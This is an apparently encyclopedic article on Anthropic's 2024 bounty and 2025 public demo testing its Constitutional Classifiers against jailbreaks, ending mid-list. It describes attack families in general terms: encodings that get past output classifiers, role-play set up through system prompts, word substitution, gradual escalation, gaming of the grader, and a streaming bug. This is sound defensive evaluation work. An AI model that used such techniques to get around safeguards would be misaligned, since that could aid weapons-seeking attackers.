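# Public jailbreak challenges against deployed AI classifier safeguards, 2024 to 2026

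## Jailbreaks, classifier safeguards and the record of broken defences before 2024

A jailbreak is an input or strategy that gets an AI model to produce what its safeguards should block. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, and some of what they learn could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers train the models to refuse requests for such help. Anthropic and OpenAI have also added classifier safeguards to some of their models, which are separate models, or probes on the main model's internal activations, that flag and block harmful exchanges. Since 2024, both companies have paid outsiders to try to get past these classifiers.

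For years before the contests, researchers published defences against hostile inputs to machine-learning systems, and other researchers broke nearly all of them, usually soon after publication.

### Why training a model to refuse was not enough

A developer first trains a model on a large body of text, then fine-tunes it, with feedback from people or other models, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued that this leaves two kinds of gap. The first comes from competing objectives. The model is trained to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing conflicts with the first two objectives. The second, which they call mismatched generalisation, arises because ordinary training covers far more kinds of text than safety training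 does, so the model understands some inputs that it has never learned to refuse.

They used these two ideas to build attacks and tested them on models including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The test requests included 32 adapted from the companies' own red teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), the kind of request that the safety training had addressed. The attacks succeeded on all 32 of these and on over 96% of the requests overall. An attack counted as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer, whether or not the answer was correct. This was a much lower bar than the later contests set.

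The explanation is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers do not understand well, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that mismatched generalisation still occurs. If the explanation is roughly correct, making models bigger will not solve the problem, because it does not resolve conflicts between their objectives and may widen the gap between what a model can read and what it has learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues concluded that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects; otherwise attackers will use abilities that the model has and the safeguard lacks. This is difficult to achieve with a classifier, which must use little enough compute to run on every message.

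### Adding layers around the model

Developers were already using filtering as one of their protections in 2023, according to Wei and colleagues. An input classifier evaluates only the prompt, and an output classifier evaluates only the answer. A later type, the exchange classifier, evaluates the answer in the context of the prompt.

With both an input and an output classifier in place, an attacker has to get a request past the first, get the model to comply, and get a usable answer past the second. Each classifier can catch attacks that the other misses. If the attacker disguises the request, the answer still has to be readable, so the output classifier can detect it. Getting the answer disguised as well means asking for that in the request, where the input classifier can detect it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the paper on Anthropic's first system of this kind,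 compares the arrangement to a stack of Swiss cheese slices: every slice has holes, but few holes go all the way through the stack.

If each of three layers of defence let through one hostile attempt in ten, and the layers failed independently, one attempt in a thousand would pass all three. That is a best case, because attackers keep what worked against one layer and adjust it until it works against the next.

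Nobody can get past a classifier that blocks every message, but such a classifier is useless. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about defences generally. Any claim that a classifier is robust should therefore come with the share of harmless messages it blocks.

### Why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on all or nearly all harmful requests in a domain. Developers fear it more than a trick that extracts a single harmful answer because of who they think the attacker is.

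Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the fullest statement of the threat. AI Safety Level 3 refers to the protections the company applies once it cannot rule out that a model would significantly help people with a basic science background to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In the report's main scenario, a non-expert works on a project for weeks or months and needs dozens of answers. Sharma and colleagues write that, for such a person to make progress, the AI would have to help with the vast majority of their questions. Its answers would have to be detailed and specific, go beyond general knowledge, and be reliably correct, because a novice cannot check them.

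The defender benefits when an attacker's project requires many answers. Suppose a strategy works on nine questions in ten and the project needs 36 answers. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting all 36 is 0.9^36, or about 2%. A real attacker can retry or look for the missing pieces elsewhere, so the true obstacle is smaller. But some of the answers that get through may be wrong, and a novice cannot tell which.

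When Anthropic activated these protections in May 2025, it said they were not intended to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. A company's report that it has seen no universal jailbreak can therefore be true even when an outsider has obtained an alarming answer.

The argument depends on this scenario, however, and Anthropic does not claim to be certain of it. A non-expert might get a complete plan from a model in a short session and then carry it out over months without further help. The company provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, and it concedes that its protection is weaker wherever a small amount of guidance is enough. Attackers who do their own jailbreaking are another problem, because a group prepared to spend months on a weapon can presumably spare some days to find a separate jailbreak for each question, and then it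 does not need a universal one. Anthropic considers it unlikely that attackers will develop their own universal jailbreaks, and regards publicly available ones as the most important threat. That ranking made sense when, by the company's own account, almost anyone could easily find and use a universal jailbreak, but it is less reassuring when the attacker is patient and skilled.

### Thirty-two defences, thirty breaks

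Most of the academic record of broken defences concerns images. An adversarial example is an input x′ that a classifier gets wrong even though x′ is very close to a natural input x, meaning that D(x, x′) ≤ ε for some distance measure D and some small ε. The two images look the same to a person. Attackers usually find x′ by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels most increases the classifier's error.

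By 2017 nobody had a dependable way of making neural networks classify adversarial images correctly, and researchers turned to detecting them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose them, and evaded all ten. They considered three attackers: one who does not know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, including its parameters, and one who knows how it was trained but has no access to the trained detector. Six of the ten methods did much worse than claimed even against the first attacker. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

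Three of the ten detectors used a neural network to judge whether an input was natural or hostile, which makes them the closest precursors of today's classifier safeguards. One, built for pictures of handwritten digits, spotted hostile inputs with 98% accuracy when the attacker didn't try to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function and attacked both together. They succeeded every time, with only about 10% more alteration to the images than they needed without the detector. Keeping the parameters secret hardly helped, since attacks developed on a substitute copy also worked on the original about 98% of the time. Another of the three took its input from the inner layers of the main network, much as a modern probe does. It caught 99% of simple attacks, but a tailored attack defeated it completely.

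These neural-network detectors were rated the least effective of all the approaches tested. The paper's explanation is that an input that can fool one network can fool two. The best of the ten defences added randomness to the classifier. On colour photographs it forced attackers to make changes about five times larger, though still too small for a person to see, and it is the only one the paper calls "not completely broken".

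Classifier safeguards are only partly comparable to the detectors of 2017, which looked for traces of tampering that an attacker could remove without losing anything. A classifier safeguard looks for harmful content, which the attacker wants to keep.

Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence they target, broke the ten detectors. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the same method on defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested all nine that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the paper terms obfuscated gradients, meaning that they left the classifier's errors in place and hid the slope that attackers follow to find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner worked around the missing slope and broke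 six of the seven completely and one partly. Their conclusion counts all seven as circumvented, as do later summaries such as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

Athalye and colleagues could not overturn the claims of the other two papers, which were modest. Both papers used adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on attacked images until it classifies them correctly. Under attack, one defence still classified 47% of images correctly, and the other classified 15% correctly against smaller changes. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* adds that adversarial training scales badly to large models and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, while provable defences typically guarantee safety only against changes too small for the eye to detect. Athalye and colleagues also note that an ensemble of defences is usually not much stronger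 than its strongest member, which is relevant to the Swiss cheese model.

Defenders learned from this, and the share of new defences that their inventors tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether better testing had produced better defences. They chose thirteen defences from three top conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and circumvented all of them with techniques already in the literature. They reported on every defence they chose, so the result does not come from leaving out defences that held. The inventors had tested against adaptive attacks, but had often reused attacks from earlier papers without properly fitting them to the new defence.

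In that paper, a defence counted as "circumvented" if attacks pushed its accuracy below what its inventors had claimed, though not necessarily to zero. Most of the thirteen gave no more protection than an undefended model, but a few retained some. The accuracy under attack of one design, which the attackers had expected to resist them, fell from 55% to 37%.

Together, the three studies report breaks in 30 of 32 defences, counting partial breaks. If a new defence is as likely to hold as those were, its chance is about 6%. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure so that a short record never produces certainty, gives 9%. Both figures depend on the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one, and it is far from clear that a commercial classifier guarding a chatbot belongs in a set of image defences from university laboratories.

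The sample is narrow, since Nicholas Carlini is an author of all three studies. The attackers also mostly had access to the defence's parameters, which chatbot users do not, although the 98% carry-over in the 2017 paper suggests that this matters less than one would hope. The largest difference between these studies and the jailbreak challenges may be in what counts as a break. Athalye and colleagues write that robustness has not increased if an attack takes ten seconds where it used to take one. The companies that run jailbreak challenges measure how many hours a break takes, and regard a safeguard that holds up a skilled attacker for a week as a considerable success.

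Defending a language model is also harder than the image record suggests, because a jailbreaker can type anything, while an image attacker had to stay within ε of a real picture. Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreak defences are harder to define, build and evaluate than image defences, and that even the old image problems remain largely unsolved. In 2024 it was reasonable to start from the low figure and ask for evidence before raising it.

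### What a paid challenge can add

That evidence could not easily come from the developer alone. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe how people who have worked hard on a defence and seen the standard attacks fail find it easy to believe that it works, just when they should be trying hardest to break it. Running many random tests is no substitute for that effort. If a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker who searches for one deliberately can have much better odds.

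Software can do part of the search for attacks on image models. Tramèr and colleagues insist that a person has to design each adaptive attack by hand, but the search itself can then follow the gradient. Text is discrete, so this kind of search works poorly on it, and Rando and colleagues observe that the best attacks on language models often come from human experts. A developer who wants a serious test therefore needs people, preferably many who think differently, and a prize gives them a reason to continue after the easy ideas have failed. A contest also has to settle in advance which questions count and what qualifies as an answer. Jailbreak research has mostly lacked an agreed definition of success.

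Contests have a weakness that the academic studies did not. Carlini and colleagues follow the old rule of cryptography that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works, but bounty hunters usually see only a chat window and whatever the company chooses to tell them. If nobody wins, the contest shows only that these participants did not find a way in within the time allowed and for the prize offered, whereas a single win shows that the defence can be broken.

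In August 2024, Anthropic extended its invitation-only bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting flaws in its publicly released models, to a safeguard system it had not yet released. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered testers early access to the system and up to $15,000 for a novel universal jailbreak in high-risk domains such as CBRN weapons and cybersecurity. A jailbreak would count as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions, but the announcement did not give the number. Entry was by invitation through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, and participants would receive detailed instructions and feedback on their attempts. Anthropic asked experienced security researchers, and anyone with a record of finding jailbreaks, to apply by 16 August and said it would contact those selected in the autumn.

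## The 2024 Anthropic bounty: no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours

About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 to participate. The contest covered only CBRN weapons, although Anthropic's announcement had listed cybersecurity among its concerns. Participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's current models, protected by an input classifier and an output classifier. Sharma and colleagues call this design Constitutional Classifiers because they generate the classifiers' training data from a set of written rules, or constitution.

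### From written rules to training data

Sharma and colleagues first tried fine-tuning the main model on successful attacks. What it learned did not transfer reliably to new settings, such as from prose to computer code, much as one would expect from Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalisation. So they used separate classifiers instead, which need many labelled examples.

The constitution lists restricted and permitted content in plain language. It permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. When the researchers trained a later version of the classifiers, adding examples drawn from the permitted half of the list improved robustness by over 40% compared with leaving them out. The researchers explain that these examples show the classifier where the boundary lies, so the developer can set a strict threshold without blocking too many harmless messages.

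A helpful-only model, which has no safety training, then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. Next, software augments the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes applying several of these changes in a row. The altered examples keep their original content and labels.

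For the bounty system, the researchers also had a language model invent new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. They kept the attacks that worked and added a nearly equal number of innocent questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. These attacks and questions together generally made up less than 2% of the training data.

To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and runs the process again, without collecting examples by hand. However, augmentation can only cover disguises that a person or model has already thought of, and a bounty pays people to think of others.

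### Scoring an answer token by token

Both classifiers in the bounty were retrained copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. The input classifier read the whole prompt inside a template that described its task, and gave its verdict as the next word. Anthropic also trained it to block any attempt to set up a code between user and model, because a classifier that sees only the answer may be unable to read a coded one. This precaution was incomplete, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier in a later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

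A chatbot displays its answer while still writing it, so the output classifier has to judge the answer before it is complete. Checking only at the end would make the user wait. The classifier therefore produces a score after every token (a word or part of a word), and the system cuts the answer off as soon as a score exceeds a threshold. To get these scores, the researchers added a small layer, called a value head, that turns the classifier's internal state after token k into a number zₖ. The sigmoid function σ converts zₖ into pₖ, the estimated probability, based on the first k tokens, that the complete answer is harmful.

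For an answer of T tokens, training minimises the loss

L = λ · L_NTP + Σₖ L_BCE(y, pₖ), summed over k = 1, …, T

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, equals −log pₖ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₖ) for a harmless one, so it grows quickly when the classifier is confident and wrong. L_NTP is the standard next-token prediction loss, which limits overfitting, and λ sets its weight. Because the sum runs over every k, the classifier is trained to recognise a harmful answer from its opening words.

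Setting pₖ = σ(zₖ) makes training stable, but it doesn't match how the system works in use, where a single high score ends the answer for good. Using the cumulative maximum, the highest score so far, makes the penalty for a false alarm reflect its effect on the user. Suppose a harmless answer is 500 tokens long, and the classifier gives 0.9 at token 50 and almost 0 everywhere else. With the direct score, this mistake adds a loss of −log 0.1, or about 2.3, at one token. With the cumulative maximum, the score stays at 0.9 from token 50 to the end, so the loss is about 2.3 at each of 451 tokens, or nearly 1,040 in total.

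The cumulative maximum has a drawback of its own. Only the highest-scoring token receives a correction, and this can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore blend the two:

pₖ = (1 − ω) · σ(zₖ) + ω · max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₖ))

The weight ω rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. From then on, the classifier trains under the conditions in which it will be used. The value head was still somewhat less accurate in tests than a classifier that gives its verdict as the next word, but the researchers chose the value head because it made streaming simpler.

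### Ten questions, and half the detail

Anthropic used another of its models, Claude 3 Opus, to score applicants' written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and invited applicants with high scores to take part. They included professors, contractors who had tested language models before, and newcomers. Anthropic counts 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

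Each participant received ten CBRN questions that Anthropic considered safe to hand out, and a description of the system's architecture. The contest therefore came closer than most to following the cryptographers' rule that the attacker should know the design, although participants could not inspect the classifiers. Anthropic would pay up to $15,000 per report, in proportion to the number of questions answered. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), it would accept only repeatable flaws that consistently produced a variety of bad outputs. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios that people broadly recognised all deployed models as "jailbreakable to some extent", so the company would have learned little from another isolated example.

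Wei and colleagues had counted any on-topic reply as an answer, but Sharma and colleagues also required a minimum level of detail. They put each question to a helpful-only model several times and had a language model turn the points that recurred in its answers into a marking scheme. A language model then counted how many of those points a participant's answer covered. An answer passed if it scored at least half of the helpful-only model's average score, which is the half-detail threshold. On one question the helpful-only answers averaged 9.2 points out of 12, so five points were enough to pass.

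For most of the contest, participants could resubmit each report once, after learning which of their answers had passed. A real novice would get no such feedback and would have to follow a set of instructions to find out whether they were any good.

The researchers estimated participants' effort from usage logs because nobody had timed them. They divided the two-month contest into equal intervals, counted the intervals in which each person sent at least one query, and multiplied by the interval's length. They chose the length that best fit the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. The estimate is 4,720 hours for all participants combined, including those who found nothing, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" corresponds to the bottom of that range. The researchers concede that participants may have overstated their hours, which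 could inflate the total. Automated querying could inflate it too, but leaving out suspiciously fast traffic changed the estimate by less than 150 hours.

The 4,720 hours come to about 26 hours per active participant. Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys, so the bounties averaged about $20 per hour of effort. That is modest pay for an experienced security researcher, though the bounties went only to those whose reports scored.

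### What the reports achieved

Participants submitted 113 reports. Anthropic set aside 28: 17 as not applicable, nine for attacking the wrong subject, and two because a resubmission had replaced them. No report contained answers to all ten questions that met the half-detail threshold.

Participants found many partial bypasses, which got answers to only some of the questions or got degraded answers. Nine reports succeeded on between seven and nine questions. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail of a helpful-only model's answer, no report succeeded on more than five. They also pooled each person's reports, since a real attacker can use a different trick for each question, and nobody succeeded on more than six under this stricter standard.

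SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), a reprint from *MIT Technology Review*, states that nobody got answers to more than five of the ten questions. That is correct for single reports at full detail, but wrong at the level of detail Anthropic was paying for.

The choice of threshold matters because the paper's definition of a universal jailbreak requires success on "the vast majority" of queries in a domain, while the contest required all ten. A strategy that works on nine of the ten questions fails the contest but arguably meets the definition, if judged only by the number of questions answered. The finding of no universal jailbreak can still be defended because the definition also requires highly detailed answers, and five out of ten at full detail is well short of a vast majority.

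The questions varied widely in difficulty, with more than 30 reports passing on the easiest and only four on the hardest. If all ten had been as easy as the easiest, someone might well have won. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

Suppose that universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate per hour of effort. If the rate were one per 1,600 hours, a contest of 4,720 hours would still end without one about 5% of the time. So the bounty gives reasonable grounds for thinking that a universal jailbreak took more than about 1,600 collective hours to find, or 1,100 if the true effort was at the bottom of the estimated range. This estimate is rough because an expert is more likely than a newcomer to find a jailbreak in an hour of work. Finding none in over 3,000 hours does not show that none exists, and Anthropic did not claim that it did.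 Mrinank Sharma, who led the work, told SecurityInfoWatch that the system was not "bulletproof" and that the question was how much effort a jailbreak would take.

### Attacking the grader instead

Participants tried gradual escalation over several messages, role-play, encodings, text inside images, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. Some used other language models to help them. The successful attacks did not include the well-known universal jailbreaks, which work on models without classifiers and leave the harmful intent of the request obvious.

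Two techniques did well by exploiting the grading. Participants reworded a question until it sounded harmless, or they asked for very long answers, which gained points through length. Sharma and colleagues reproduce one answer that scored eight points out of 12, close to the helpful-only average of 9.2, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned the dangerous substance. The answer gave general technical advice that shared vocabulary with a real answer. After reading the high-scoring reports, the researchers judged many of the answers far less useful than their scores implied.

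Anthropic might have caught some of these with an extra check that it used in later automated tests but not in the bounty. The check required a language model to confirm that the text answered the original harmful question.

If the grader was too generous, the safeguards did better than the counts suggest, and the seven-, eight- and nine-question reports are less alarming. But the payment rules biased the results in the safeguards' favor. Participants were paid for answers at half detail and never saw their exact scores, so they had no reason to aim for full detail and little way of knowing when they had reached it. The finding that no report passed on more than five questions at full detail therefore comes from participants who were not paid to reach that level. The researchers acknowledge that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

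The marking scheme also rewards resemblance to what an unrestricted, helpful-only Claude would have written. A correct answer that took a different approach could therefore lose marks, and an answer that copied the model's mistakes could gain them. Half the points may not mean half the practical value, because one missing detail can make a procedure fail. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme had trouble separating harmless background knowledge from actionable information, and that it could err in either direction.

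### What each layer stopped, and what it cost

The researchers ran a random tenth of the contest prompts through several configurations of the system to see which part blocked the attacks. They counted an attack as successful if it met the half-detail threshold.

| Configuration | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, no safeguards | about 16% |
| Claude with ordinary safety training | about 14% |
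| The same, with the input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The top row looks odd because a model with no safeguards should answer nearly everything. Sharma and colleagues suspect that participants changed the meaning of the questions so much to evade the classifiers that even a fully cooperative model no longer gave the answers needed to pass grading.

Safety training alone hardly helped against these prompts. The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that would have worked on ordinary Claude, and adding the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest. However, the 0.5% rate is for a single prompt, and an attacker can send many. If each prompt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who sent 200 would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A single success would answer only one question, which is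 far less than a universal jailbreak would achieve.

The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate Anthropic described as impractically high. Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who took part in the bounty, told SecurityInfoWatch that the system would "frequently refuse to answer basic, non-malicious questions" about biology and chemistry. He was otherwise impressed and said that evaluations on this scale were rare.

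The refusal rate affects how to interpret the whole contest, because a classifier could win by blocking everything, and one that blocks 44% of ordinary messages is a good part of the way there. It also affects the participant count. At that rate, someone who sent 15 ordinary messages would expect six or seven refusals, so three blocks are weak evidence that a participant was seriously attempting a jailbreak.

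Anthropic investigated one report that at first appeared to be a universal jailbreak and found a programming error. After the output classifier had flagged an answer as harmful, the system could still deliver up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 words of English. Sharma and colleagues attribute this result to the infrastructure and do not count it against the classifiers.

The statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on leaving this report out. Leaving it out is fair in a study of classifiers, but less satisfying for anyone who wants to know whether the safeguard would have kept weapons information from an attacker, since an attacker does not care which component let the text through. The researchers sensibly conclude that companies should test the surrounding software as well as the classifier.

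### A cheaper system that the bounty did not test

After the contest, Anthropic redesigned the classifiers to make them practical to deploy. It greatly expanded the list of permitted content, used more training data and more kinds of data augmentation, and reset the thresholds. It also built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model.

The best-known results come from a version of the classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. In their summary, Sharma and colleagues report running 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The classifiers increased compute by an estimated 23.7%, based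 on token prices.

Some details favour the redesign. The test prompts included thousands built from techniques the researchers had kept out of the classifiers' training, as well as attacks designed specifically for classifiers. An attack succeeded if it covered a quarter of the topics in a helpful-only answer, a lower threshold than in the bounty, but no single technique got answers to all ten test questions. The researchers also checked whether the output classifier acted soon enough by cutting each blocked answer at the token where the system would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of attempts, the answer already contained harmful information by that point.

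When Sharma and colleagues applied the new method to the bounty's own constitution, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, a 25-fold improvement on the prototype's 44%. This is a fairer comparison than the 0.38-point figure, because the prototype covered all CBRN weapons, and a wider range of forbidden subjects causes more false alarms.

Averages over ordinary traffic also understate how often the classifiers block people who ask about chemistry, because most people never do. The classifiers for chemical weapons blocked 3.4% of users' conversations about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself. They wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 1.5% of the easier chemistry questions in MMLU, another benchmark. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness,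 and the researchers conclude that the small ones lacked the expertise to tell difficult chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

Wei and colleagues argue that a safeguard should be about as sophisticated as the model it protects. The bounty prototype met this condition because it used Sonnet to guard Sonnet. The redesign used smaller classifiers to save money. Sharma and colleagues found in their experiments that smaller classifiers were less robust, though more data and better training may have made up for the loss.

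The bounty cannot show whether they did, because its participants attacked the prototype. Anthropic did run a sample of their prompts through the redesign under the bounty's constitution, and fewer succeeded than against the prototype. But participants had developed those prompts by trial and error against the prototype, so the researchers note that the results "may not be fully representative." At the end of 2024, Anthropic had one system that had withstood two months of human effort but was too obstructive to deploy, and another that was practical to deploy but had faced only automated attacks and reused prompts. The company opened a public demo in February 2025 to get a more realistic test.

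### From ten questions to a fifty-step process

A safeguard that lets an attacker get detailed answers to six questions in ten might still be a good one, and Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model to explain why. In their model, a weapon project consists of N independent steps, all of which must succeed. A step has a 95% chance of success if the attacker has an answer as detailed as a helpful-only model's, 50% if the answer has half the detail, and 5% if it has less.

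For the guarded system, the paper assumes the attacker does as well as the best participant did across all of that participant's reports. At each step, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer and a 40% chance of getting one with half the detail. The chance of ten fully detailed answers in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

He can still complete some steps with weaker answers, so the chance of completing a step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps this gives 0.77^50, about two in a million. With an unrestricted model it would be 0.95^50, or 7.7%, so the safeguards cut the attacker's chances by a factor of about 36,000. Sharma and colleagues simulated this process and report a median reduction of 100,000-fold. The median is higher because it gives little weight to the rare runs in which nearly every answer is detailed, and those runs account for much of the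 average chance of success.

The researchers present this as an illustration and list reasons to distrust it. Real steps depend on one another, some are harder than others, and a novice who gets a bad answer can ask again. They also think the 60% figure favors the attacker, given the feedback in the contest and the flaws in the grading. The benefit also depends heavily on N, the number of steps. For a ten-step project, the same assumptions reduce the chance of success from 60% to about 7%, a useful but not decisive reduction.

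The most important assumption is that the steps are independent, and a universal jailbreak violates it. If the attacker has a 60% chance of finding a universal jailbreak that gives him full detail at every step, and otherwise gets half detail at every step, each step still has a 60% chance of full detail and a 77% chance of success. But the chance of ten fully detailed answers in a row rises from 0.6% to 60%, because a strategy that works once works every time.

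| Steps in the project | Unrestricted model | Guarded, steps independent | Guarded, universal jailbreak or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 36% |
| 25 | 28% | 0.15% | 17% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 4.6% |

In the last column the classifiers reduce the danger by less than half, however long the project.

The contest results suggest a different pattern. Success depended strongly on the question, with four reports passing on the hardest and more than 30 on the easiest. An attacker who faces this pattern fails at the same steps each time. If one of those steps is indispensable and he cannot get the answer elsewhere, the project stops, and the safeguards protect better than the independent model implies. They protect much less if he can look up the missing answers in a library.

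Even a rare universal jailbreak can account for most of the attackers' average chance of success. If one attacker in a hundred has one and the other 99 face independent odds at each step, the average chance of completing a 50-step project across all 100 is about 0.08%. That is more than 350 times what it would be if none of them had one, and nearly all of it comes from the one attacker. If that attacker posts the method online, the other 99 can use it too.

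## The February 2025 public demo: four participants pass all eight levels

The demo opened on 3 February 2025 and ran for seven days. This time anyone could take part. Participants attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers that Anthropic had trained only on chemical weapons, whereas the bounty had covered all CBRN weapons. Sharma and colleagues wanted to test the system and gather data to improve it before they used the method in Anthropic's products.

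### Eight levels and a frozen classifier

Each of the demo's eight levels had one question about chemical weapons, and a participant passed the level by getting Claude to answer it in enough detail. To count as universal, a single jailbreak strategy had to produce detailed answers to all eight questions, compared with ten in the bounty.

Claude graded the answers automatically, comparing each one with a helpful-only model's answer, as in the bounty. Each question had its own pass mark, which Anthropic published in its May 2025 safeguards report. Participants whose answers fell short could adjust the attack and resubmit dozens of times, whereas in the bounty they could usually resubmit a report only once.

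Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week. If it had patched weaknesses as they appeared, participants would have attacked a slightly different system every day, and nobody could have said how much work it took to break any one version.

The grader, Claude, refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% of those for question 4. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 1% of the question 4 refusals would have become passes if a helpful-only model had graded them, with extra steps to decode disguised answers. Across all questions, rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of results. Most affected participants ran the grader again. Anthropic corrected the errors and regraded the two people who had passed question 7 but not question 8, and the number of full passes stayed at four. Grading errors are therefore unlikely to have changed the outcome, although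 someone whose question 4 answers Claude repeatedly refused to grade may have given up.

### Five days without a full pass

VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported that on the first day nobody had broken the model by Anthropic's definition. However, participants, including the prolific pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, had reported an interface fault that let people move up through the levels without jailbreaking the model. Anthropic's published results do not mention the fault, so it is unclear whether the counts for the lower levels include anyone who advanced this way. The fault probably did not affect the winners, because Anthropic examined all four full passes before it paid.

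The demo offered no prize at first. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes a Twitter user who complained that the company was having the community do its work "with no reward". On 5 February, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels by any means, and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. On 9 February, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, posted that one participant had done so, but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). By the time the demo closed on 10 February, three more participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic published the results on 13 February and the winners' names on 18 February.

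Sharma and colleagues write that the system "resisted jailbreaking attempts for five of the planned seven days". This is true only if a jailbreak means passing all eight levels. The eventual winners must have passed lower levels during those five days, and hundreds of people passed at least one level during the week.

The five days it took for someone to pass all eight levels also reflect how many hours a person can work in a day. Anthropic estimates that each of the four successful participants needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50. Someone who started when the demo opened and worked six and a half hours a day would have reached about 33 hours at the end of the fifth day. The fact that nobody passed all eight levels sooner therefore adds little information beyond the estimated hours.

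The deadline also affects the 50-hour average, which includes only people who finished within the week. A participant who needed 80 hours was very unlikely to do so. The two who were stuck on the last question might have passed it with a few more days.

### One universal jailbreak among four full passes

Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass all eight levels and won $10,000. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, won $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. Hunter Senft-Grupp and Andres Aldana also passed every level.

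Anthropic classed Senft-Grupp's jailbreak as borderline universal. It needed substantial changes for some of the questions, and he had to supply parts of the answer himself to pass the last one. That requirement would seriously hinder the novice in Anthropic's threat scenario, who doesn't know the answer, but it would matter less to someone who already knew part of the chemistry.

Sharma and colleagues state only that Tagliabue's and Aldana's jailbreaks did not meet the contest guidelines' criteria for universality. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* explains that the two used several individual jailbreaks to get through the levels.

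Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid $55,000, because it decided to also reward Senft-Grupp and Aldana, who had passed every level but won neither prize. The two therefore received $25,000 in total, and their average of $12,500 was more than Tagliabue won for being first.

Sharma and colleagues list four families of attack among the most successful:

- ciphers and other encodings, which got answers past the output classifier
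- role-play, which participants often set up through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation
- harmless words in place of harmful ones
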